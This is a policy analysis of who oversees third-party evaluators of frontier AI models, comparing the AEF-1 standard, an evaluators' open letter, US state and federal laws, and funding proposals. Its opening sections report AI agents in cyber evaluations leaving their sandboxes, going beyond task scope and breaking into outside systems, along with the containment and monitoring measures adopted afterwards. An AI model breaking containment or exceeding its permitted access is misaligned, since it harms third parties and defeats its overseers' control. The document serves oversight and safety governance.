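Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It announced on 31 August that the external evaluations had resumed, so they were suspended for less than six weeks. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

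By default, a test must now run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. Before the test, evaluators should have the model try to break out under close human supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for targets elsewhere. The prompt must state which systems are off limits, phrased as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment that may be false. A monitor must watch each run and, if the model leaves the agreed scope, end the run and alert a person.

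These practices address the known causes, and several safeguards would have to fail before the same thing happened again. However, the evaluators do most of the checking themselves, and the published terms do not provide for Anthropic or anyone else to verify it. Anthropic has separately promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. If an evaluator skipped a step under a tight deadline, Anthropic might again find out only after an incident.

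The other developers have described their changes in less detail. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and sets rules for monitoring and stopping the tests. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI also said it looked forward to continuing its partnership with Irregular, which later published its assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

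Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it had a new containment process. The company plans a white paper on good practice. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gives no dates, named owners or criteria for judging the fixes. The post also doesn't give a total number of incidents.

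Agents in one of the UK AISI's own cyber tests also acted outside their task that July. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so the failure differed from Irregular's. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI, longer than Irregular took, but published its findings the next day, including the number of incidents and the models involved. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after strengthening its controls with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

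### Who could have inspected Irregular

Irregular's customers held nearly all the power over it.

| Question | Irregular's cyber tests |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, as Irregular's customer |
| Who sets the scope? | Irregular designs the scenarios; the developer supplies the model and decides which protections to switch off |
| Who receives the report? | The developer |
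| Who may publish? | The contracts are not public; Irregular published its account of the incidents after three of its customers had spoken |
| Who may sanction? | The developer, by stopping the tests or ending the contract |

A developer could therefore order a correction, as Anthropic in effect did, but only once it knew that something was wrong, and each developer could examine only its own runs. Irregular worked with all four developers but learned of the fault from one of them. An inspector with access to the shared environment could have found the fault for every customer at once.

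Supervision by customers also makes an evaluator less independent. Under the new terms, Anthropic helps decide whether an evaluator may use the internet when testing Anthropic's models. The safety reasons for this are obvious, but a developer could use the same influence to keep a test narrow, a conflict of interest that an outside inspector with no model to sell would not have.

No such inspector is known to have existed. In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They were campaigning for a bill to license independent verifiers, but Google's long silence, which came to light later, supports their argument. A public authority that could revoke evaluators' designations would at least have had leverage over any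 evaluator that needed its approval.

Members of Congress could ask questions, but a letter from one member does not oblige a company to answer. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and called its reply insufficient. In his second letter, Casar (2026) rightly asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs.

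In October, the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defence (CISA) responded with advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. These include verifying containment before restarting, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies also suggest independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but leave the decision to resume tests to an organisation's own leadership.

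The Record noted in August that the break-ins could raise questions under existing computer misuse and data protection laws, though it was unclear whether any authority was investigating. Tom's Guide reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has since opened an investigation of AI laboratories. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, but it is unclear whether the investigation covers the laboratories' contractors.

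METR's investigation of the four Anthropic incidents may be able to establish what Anthropic knew about the test setup, because Anthropic has granted METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and will let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. The access Anthropic has described covers its own records and staff, so METR would probably need Irregular's consent to see Irregular's records.

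## The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard for evaluators

No public inspector was checking evaluators like Irregular, but some evaluators had already written rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators and research groups, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio uses to review its own tests of OpenAI's models. The Forum has no legal power over its members or over the developers who decide what those members can see.

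### The Forum's members and chair

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The current chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and the first-named author of AEF-1. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a post critical of the Forum, put its membership at twelve organisations. They include METR and Guidelight, and Guidelight's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Not all members are mainly evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, is a digital rights advocacy group.

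The Forum's members know from experience how a developer can spoil a test, which a new regulator would have to learn. They also have a stake in the rules. The Forum's chair works for Transluce, which agreed in November to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests and is therefore covered by the Forum's standard. US accountants regulated themselves in a similar way before 2002.

### What AEF-1 requires

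AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its rule on independence is that the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). This allows a developer to pay its evaluator, as some of SecureBio's clients do. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also addresses pay that depends on the findings.

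Adan and colleagues summarise the minimum access as open-ended queries, meaning evaluators can ask the model whatever they like. An evaluator held to a fixed list of questions could not follow up a surprising answer. Ideally, evaluators would also see the model's internal workings. They need enough computing power to repeat tests and explore new ones, and enough time, often 20 business days or more under AEF-1.

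The evaluator should control the scope of the work, the methods and the presentation of the results. It should also be open about its methods, so that readers can judge whether the test supports the conclusion.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Its checklist includes specific questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Staff who own equity in the developer should also recuse themselves from the evaluation.

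These conditions mostly concern whether an evaluator is free to find and report the truth. An evaluator could meet them and still leave a test environment connected to the internet, so AEF-1 would not have helped much with Irregular's failures.

### When an evaluation falls short

An evaluator that ignores AEF-1 does not break any law or lose a licence. The Forum could presumably expel a member, but it is not known to have disciplined one. In practice, the consequence is that the evaluator discloses where it fell short. SecureBio still published its shortened test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, and recorded that the test did not fully meet the standard.

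OpenAI caused the shortfall. AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluations, but many of them depend on the developer, and the Forum's members can only accept inadequate terms or decline the work. If they declined, the public would have only the developer's own claims. They would also have to decline often, because outside evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR. A standard that most evaluations fail is still useful because evaluators can cite its published figure when they ask for more time. It would be more useful if developers had signed it too.

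Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see a consensus emerging on the conditions evaluators need, but little discussion of the institutions that would ensure those conditions. They warn that the whole field is open to capture because bodies to accredit evaluators or settle disputes barely exist.

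Making such rules compulsory also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This is a reason to continue voluntary work alongside legal duties, but a weaker reason to rely on voluntary work alone, since a company that would do only the minimum under a law could do nothing without one.

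### The September 2026 letter

The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, which had more than 200 signatories by October, addresses this weakness by directing its five conditions at developers.

The first is that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent", with full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant commercial business with them, or offer them any payment or reward that depends on their findings. The bar on other business is much stricter than the disclosure called for in AEF-1, and Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic appears to breach it, but the letter does not define "significant". METR takes no fees from developers, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it uses the access and tokens they provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A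 strict reader might count that as a business benefit, though METR would look much more independent than Accenture.

The bar would also keep large consultancies out of a market in which several signatories' own organisations work. Those signatories may therefore benefit from it, but the argument for the bar doesn't depend on who makes it. A firm that sells a product has a reason to evaluate it leniently.

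Under the second condition, developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. The third condition, openness, is that evaluators should be able to describe their methods, their access and the terms of their work, and to speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact material to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, though "intellectual property" could cover a lot. It must make any redactions within a time limit, because it could otherwise keep a report unpublished by never finishing its review.

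The fourth condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and have funding that would continue after a dispute with the developer. The fifth is that they have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's requirement that Apollo choose its interviewees from an approved list does not come close, and neither does Anthropic's right to approve what SecureBio publishes. The signatories acknowledge that someone still has to codify and enforce conditions like theirs.

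| Question | Evaluations under AEF-1 | Embedded evaluations under the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | Usually the developer, by granting access | The developer, which should choose several |
| Who pays? | A developer may pay, but without financial control | Anyone, if pay does not depend on findings and would survive a dispute |
| Who sets the scope? | The evaluator | The evaluator, with a senior employee's access |
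| Who receives the report? | The developer, and the public if the evaluator publishes | The developer, its board and the public |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator, which controls how it presents results | The evaluator, after a time-limited redaction process |
| Who may sanction? | Nobody with legal power | Nobody with legal power |

### The developers' account and the auditors' proposal

The AI Evaluator Forum is separate from the similarly named Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own association. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published a report on how its member companies use outside assessors. It presents these as current and emerging practices and stresses that they are not prescribed standards. According to the report, developers bring in outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths they expect to be most informative.

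The report describes three ways outside evaluators can help. They can check the developer's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, for instance by asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. They can try their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. They can also supply expertise and extra staff during busy periods.

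Only the second use gives evaluators the choice of methods that AEF-1 calls for. Extra hands help a developer but don't provide much of a check on it. Confirmation is harder to classify, because the assessor works within the developer's framework but can still reject its conclusion. METR did so in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use that METR had not designed. METR considered the survey little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

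The Frontier Model Forum also says that outsiders who repeat a test using its documented procedure can find coding errors, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. Repeating tests could also be a way to check evaluators' work. AEF-1's rules on openness should give a second evaluator the procedure, but not access to the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose a higher standard than either association. They compare their proposed audits with today's assessments on nine dimensions, including access, rigour, independence and continuous monitoring. AEF-1 sets a minimum, whereas their four assurance levels grade how much confidence an audit can support. According to a summary by RockCyber, a security firm, they recommend the first level as the baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not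 yet technically or organisationally feasible. RockCyber says that secure access to non-public information is what makes an assessment strong.

A grade is more useful to readers than a pass, because two evaluations could both satisfy AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest and still deserve very different amounts of trust. One might be based on a week of questions to a model, and the other on months with a company's internal records. Someone has to award the grade, which is why Brundage and colleagues want an accrediting body to supervise auditors. AEF-1 has no equivalent body.

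### Donors as overseers

METR is funded by donations, and the commitments of about $71 million it announced in August protect it from developers in the way the letter's fourth condition recommends. If a developer ended METR's access, METR could still pay its staff, but it could not use the money to regain that access.

Donors oversee a nonprofit mainly through the grant. They can specify what the money is for, ask for progress reports and decline to renew. This gives them some influence over which risks an evaluator studies and how large it grows. But they can do little to judge whether a particular finding is right, because a foundation usually has no access to the model and often lacks the expertise to repeat the test.

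Evaluators have adopted their own policies to fill some of this gap. Transluce publishes a policy on independence and transparency. METR said in one report that it had recently established a conflict-of-interest policy, which weighs the skills a project requires against potential bias. In the policy's main test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, METR writes down every potential conflict of the staff on an assessment and what each person contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would trust the assessment materially less.

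That question is better than those on most checklists because it covers kinds of conflict that nobody thought to list. But METR imagines the outsider's answer, and staff who know and respect a colleague will probably find that colleague's conflict less worrying than a stranger would. METR could address this by always publishing the written details, with private information removed, so that real outsiders can answer.

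Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. She compares direct payment by laboratories to the market for bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. A pool would also reduce the influence of individual donors, though whoever ran it would need a way to choose evaluators.

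### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's first post, on 28 November 2026, argued that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry to count as independent. It said that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post about its loopholes, and the Forum is not known to have answered that post. His criticisms vary in strength, so each needs checking separately.

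The checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who recently left the company, or hopes to join it soon, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report that covers OpenAI, but whose earlier job is not mentioned in the report's checklist.

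Bak-Coleman is right about the question, but AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader and should cover both cases. That duty seems to have worked at least once. METR's own report disclosed that one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and that disclosure is Bak-Coleman's source.

Disclosure was a weak remedy there. METR estimated in that report that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The finding could alarm people who worry about safety and please investors, so readers cannot tell from its direction whether the hope of a job affected it. AEF-1 already removes shareholders from an evaluation. A job offer can be worth more than a small shareholding, so it is hard to see why someone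 negotiating one should stay on the evaluation. But excluding everyone who has worked at a laboratory would deprive the field of much of its expertise. Asking evaluators about past employment within a fixed look-back period would take almost no effort.

**Competitors and relatives.** AEF-1 forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid control by the developer's rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum's letter largely closes this gap for embedded evaluators, since it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. Bak-Coleman also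 argues that the standard is too lenient about family and friends. In an invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in a company to his sister before assessing it. No specific question on the checklist covers this gift, so it would fall only under the general duty.

Bak-Coleman objects that a donor can fund an evaluation of an AI company while holding an undisclosed stake in that company. The checklist question he cites about equity covers a company's stake in the evaluator, not a donor's stake in the company. The general duty could extend to a donor's investments, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own.

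It is uncertain how much such a stake matters. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic would profit from a favourable report only if the donation affected the findings, and the money often reaches the evaluator through a foundation. Some donors also give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, which might incline an evaluator they fund towards alarming findings. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. He answers that public trust depends on how the arrangement looks as well as on whether anyone was influenced. His argument is sound, and the Forum could address it by having evaluators ask major donors about their holdings and publish the replies.

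**Future access.** Bak-Coleman's most serious criticism is that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR and Redwood admitted something similar about their report on the Hugging Face attack.

METR's record also contains the best evidence that harsh findings don't always lead to exclusion. In May METR publicly rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report. By mid-August, according to NDTV, Anthropic was supplying it with internal data for another assessment, and in October Anthropic gave METR roughly an employee's access, which no other evaluator had. But METR is among the best-known evaluators in the field, and dropping it would have hurt Anthropic's reputation. A small firm that depends on fees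 could expect less protection.

AEF-1 has trouble with this because it judges one evaluation at a time, while the pressure comes from wanting access for the next one. The letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings arguably covers a return invitation, but a developer never has to explain why it didn't send one. A pattern across many decisions would be easier to detect. If evaluators recorded every request for access, the developer's answer, and what they had last published about that developer, a few years of data might show whether critics get fewer invitations. The Forum's members already have most of those records.

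## US state and federal schemes to designate evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum can make rules only for evaluators who agree to follow them. In 2026 several US states passed laws that use public authority instead, the two most important being those of California and Illinois. California will decide which evaluators are qualified but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, but no public body there decides who is qualified. Neither scheme will be fully running before 2028, so for now they can be judged only by what the laws allow.

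### California's designation and registry

SB 813, one of two laws California enacted on 9 September 2026, concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Its source was Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for them, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedures for revoking it. The law sets no date for designating anyone, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for evaluators to obtain their designation.

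Applicants will have to show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. While writing the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore be among those who help decide what their future evaluators have to prove.

Each year, a designated IVO must tell the agency and the Legislature about its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings. The agency's procedures for ending a designation must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor records and security lapses. The law doesn't require the agency to examine finished audits. The agency could add such checks to its procedures, but without them it would probably learn of a bad audit only from a complaint or an accident.

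A developer has little legal reason to hire an IVO. Under an early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This weakens demand for IVOs, but it also removes a strong temptation to look for the most lenient one, since a certificate now brings little protection in court.

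The companion law, AB 1405, is more coercive. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry. Auditors join by supplying information and paying an annual fee, so registration is weaker evidence of competence than designation under SB 813. But the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

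How much AB 1405 covers depends on what counts as an audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, it would not cover many of the tests that SecureBio and Irregular run before a model's release, including the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026.

The legislature also softened the rules on employment. An earlier version of AB 1405, which CalMatters also summarises, would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. If the work had counted as a covered audit, this rule would still have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic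 during an assessment of the company, but not to someone who waited until the audit was over.

Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules. The exemption is understandable because accountants already have detailed ethical rules, and it should bring more auditors into the market. If the agency decides that an exempt accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The board has experience disciplining professionals, but it may know little about AI.

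The agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for a July 2025 version, and the final scheme may cost more or less.

### Illinois's mandatory audits

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit.

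The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these, roughly, as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied.

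The auditor therefore checks mainly whether the company kept its promises, and the Act doesn't require an opinion on whether a model is safe. The framework must cover ten subjects, including internal use of models and the use of outside assessors, but the developer decides how strict to be on each. A developer could set lax thresholds, comply with them and pass the audit. Even an audit limited to promises would be useful, though, because outsiders currently struggle to check whether developers keep them.

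An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer judges this when it hires the auditor. No official approves the choice or can remove an auditor for bad work.

Under the Act, the auditor's pay must not depend on the results, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that term. If it means owning shares, a firm like Accenture, which has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, might qualify as Anthropic's auditor, while a broader reading would exclude it. AB 1405 is clearer because it expressly covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and stop evaluators from selling advice or remedial work to any company they evaluate.

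The developer also controls most of what happens to the report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish separately and allows the developer to require confidentiality.

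Officials who request the audit report are entitled only to a redacted version, and no provision requires a developer to give them the unredacted one. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to receive some.

The Act leaves a similar gap for employees. It forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside auditor. Employees who remember OpenAI's dismissals may therefore prefer to take a concern to the Attorney General, who has more power to act on it than an auditor but is less likely to understand it.

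| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | State agency designates applicants on their expertise, methods and independence | Auditor supplies information and pays a fee | Developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence |
| Conflict rules | No dependence on the assessed company; pay at market rates, not tied to results | No interest likely to impair independence; no job-seeking with the company during the audit | No financial interest in each other; pay not tied to results |
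| Review after entry | IVO's annual report to the agency | Investigation of alleged violations | None by a public body |
| Grounds for removal | Procedures must consider conflicts, misstatements, poor work and security lapses | Any violation of the law | None |
| Penalties | Loss or suspension of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | For developers only: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
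| Who receives reports | The agency and Legislature receive the annual report on methods, governance and funding | The audited company receives the audit report | The developer; officials and the public see redacted copies |

The two states' laws could complement each other. A developer could satisfy Illinois's law by hiring an IVO that California had designated, though nothing requires it to. It would then have an auditor that could lose its designation.

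### Connecticut's pilot and other state plans

Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, is more modest. Kalkar and colleagues write that it lets the Department of Consumer Protection select up to five expert-led IVOs for a pilot. Companies can volunteer to have the IVOs assess their AI systems against the state's own standards of risk and harm. A verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may give companies more reason to take part than California's law does.

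Because Connecticut sets the standards, the company has less influence over the test than in Illinois, where the auditor works largely from a framework the company wrote. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five independent verification organizations (IVOs), so officials could realistically follow each one closely. The pilot would also be a good opportunity to have two IVOs assess the same system and compare the results.

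Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the Attorney General license evaluators who are independent of the AI industry, and revoke their licences if their methods became obsolete. This ground for revocation suits AI unusually well, because even an honest and careful evaluator's methods can become outdated within a year.

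### Federal bills and the White House accord

Two federal proposals would combine the licensing of evaluators with regular assessments of developers, which California and Illinois have separated. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce. CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, would develop standards for the assessments. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have CAISI license the evaluators, who would also audit twice a year. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the first as introduced and the second as a draft.

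The draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a survey of what the assurance profession lacks, points out that nobody knows who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. It argues that open-ended liability discourages firms from entering the field. A small nonprofit could hardly survive one lawsuit over a catastrophe.

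But the protection is broad. Carelessness is not wilful misconduct, and Irregular's failures looked like carelessness. If the immunity extended to harm done during a test, a company might be unable to sue an evaluator whose misconfigured environment had let a model break into the company's systems. The main sanction for negligence would then be CAISI's power to withdraw a licence, and CAISI would have to inspect evaluators closely to use that power well. One practitioner Fathom interviewed favours specialist insurance, which would protect small evaluators and still compensate victims. However, insurers would need a history of claims to set a price, and the field has little.

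Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A serious but less immediate weakness would not trigger any action.

The federal government currently relies on a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. The accord is not legally enforceable, so nobody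 can compel OpenAI to go beyond the agreements it made with Apollo and others in November.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September that the White House could accomplish a lot by phone, without a new law. Officials would tell developers that they wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, and would call a chief executive when something needed investigating. He thinks the companies would probably comply because they wouldn't want to risk the consequences of refusing. Leicht calls this arrangement "objectionable" and would prefer a law, but he doubted that Congress would pass one in time.

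Leicht may be right that the companies would comply. The arrangement would then work as directive oversight, although its formal powers would be only advisory. It could also lapse without a decision to end it if the official lost interest and stopped calling. Leicht's more durable options include government contracts with evaluators and a self-regulatory organisation in which the industry agrees on standards and designates evaluators under the government's guidance. He reports that many observers expect such an organisation either never to form or to have little enforcement power.

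### A separate body to assign and pay evaluators

None of the state laws takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The proposal that Kalkar and colleagues published in November 2026 would. (Two of the four work at Humane Intelligence, a company that provides evaluation services, and the paper argues for evaluating the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that develop it. That would enlarge their employer's market, though they could also be right.)

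Under their design, a government agency or private nonprofit that does no evaluations itself would first designate evaluators, deciding which ones qualify and for which kinds of work. Approval to assess AI tutors in schools, for example, wouldn't cover testing hacking ability. At first the body would check only what it can already verify, such as expertise and internal quality controls. It would require validated methods once they exist.

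The money would come from compulsory fees on developers, based on the expected amount of work. A fund administrator would collect the fees. It would be part of the designation body but governed separately, and neither developers nor evaluators would help run it. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for the board that oversees company auditors.

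Evaluators would then bid for each job by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would reject inadequate bids before comparing prices, and would choose among the rest by competition or rotation. The developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

The fund would pay the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, whatever the findings were. The developer and the designation body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limitations. If the developer disputed a finding, a panel of other designated evaluators would review it. This idea is borrowed from British financial regulation.

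Finally, the designation body would check the evaluators' work by examining some evaluations chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences and some that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments and have its designation reviewed.

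Reviewing a file can reveal a missing step or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data, but someone may have to repeat the test to discover that the data were wrong. The design sets aside part of the fund for replication, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal, and the California and Illinois laws don't provide for it.

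*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already proposed a simpler pool, the AI Assessment Fund. Leading companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At $19 billion to $100 billion in spending per company, each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, which the paper compares to the audit fees of large US companies. Donors could also contribute. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them off a company after a set period.

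This fund could start without new legislation, but contributions would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founders together and provide the first money. A developer unhappy with its assessors could stop paying, though it couldn't replace them. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fee would address this problem but require new legislation.

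| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Kalkar and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The developer | A developer that wants one | The fund administrator |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may, at market rates | Developers, through a compulsory fund |
| Who sets the scope? | The Act | The developer and the IVO, by agreement | The evaluator's plan, subject to review |
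| Who receives the report? | The developer; officials get a redacted copy | Left to the contract | The developer and the designation body |
| Who may publish? | The developer must, with redactions | Left to the contract | Every evaluation produces a public statement |
| Who may sanction? | The Attorney General can seek fines from the developer; nobody can remove the auditor | The agency can end an IVO's designation | The designation body can penalise or remove evaluators |

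### A dispute over access

Suppose an auditor asks to see the logs of a developer's own AI agents to check whether the developer followed its framework when it used a new model internally. The developer replies that the logs contain trade secrets and offers a summary written by its staff instead.

In Illinois, the auditor would have the better legal argument because the Act entitles it to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect trade secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the logs on the developer's premises without taking notes, but the Act gives the developer no right to withhold necessary material. However, the two sides could disagree about what is necessary, and the Illinois General Assembly did not name anyone to decide or create a private right to sue.

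If a developer refused to give its auditor access to logs, the auditor could decline to certify the audit, which would be a serious threat close to the annual deadline. It could also describe the refusal in its report, since access is one of the legal requirements it has to check. The developer would then publish that report, with whatever redactions it could justify. After that, only the Attorney General could act. Failing to obtain the required audit carries a fine, but refusing access is not listed as a separate offence, so the state would have to argue that an audit without the logs was not the audit the Act requires. If the state won, the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The developer could hire a different auditor the following year.

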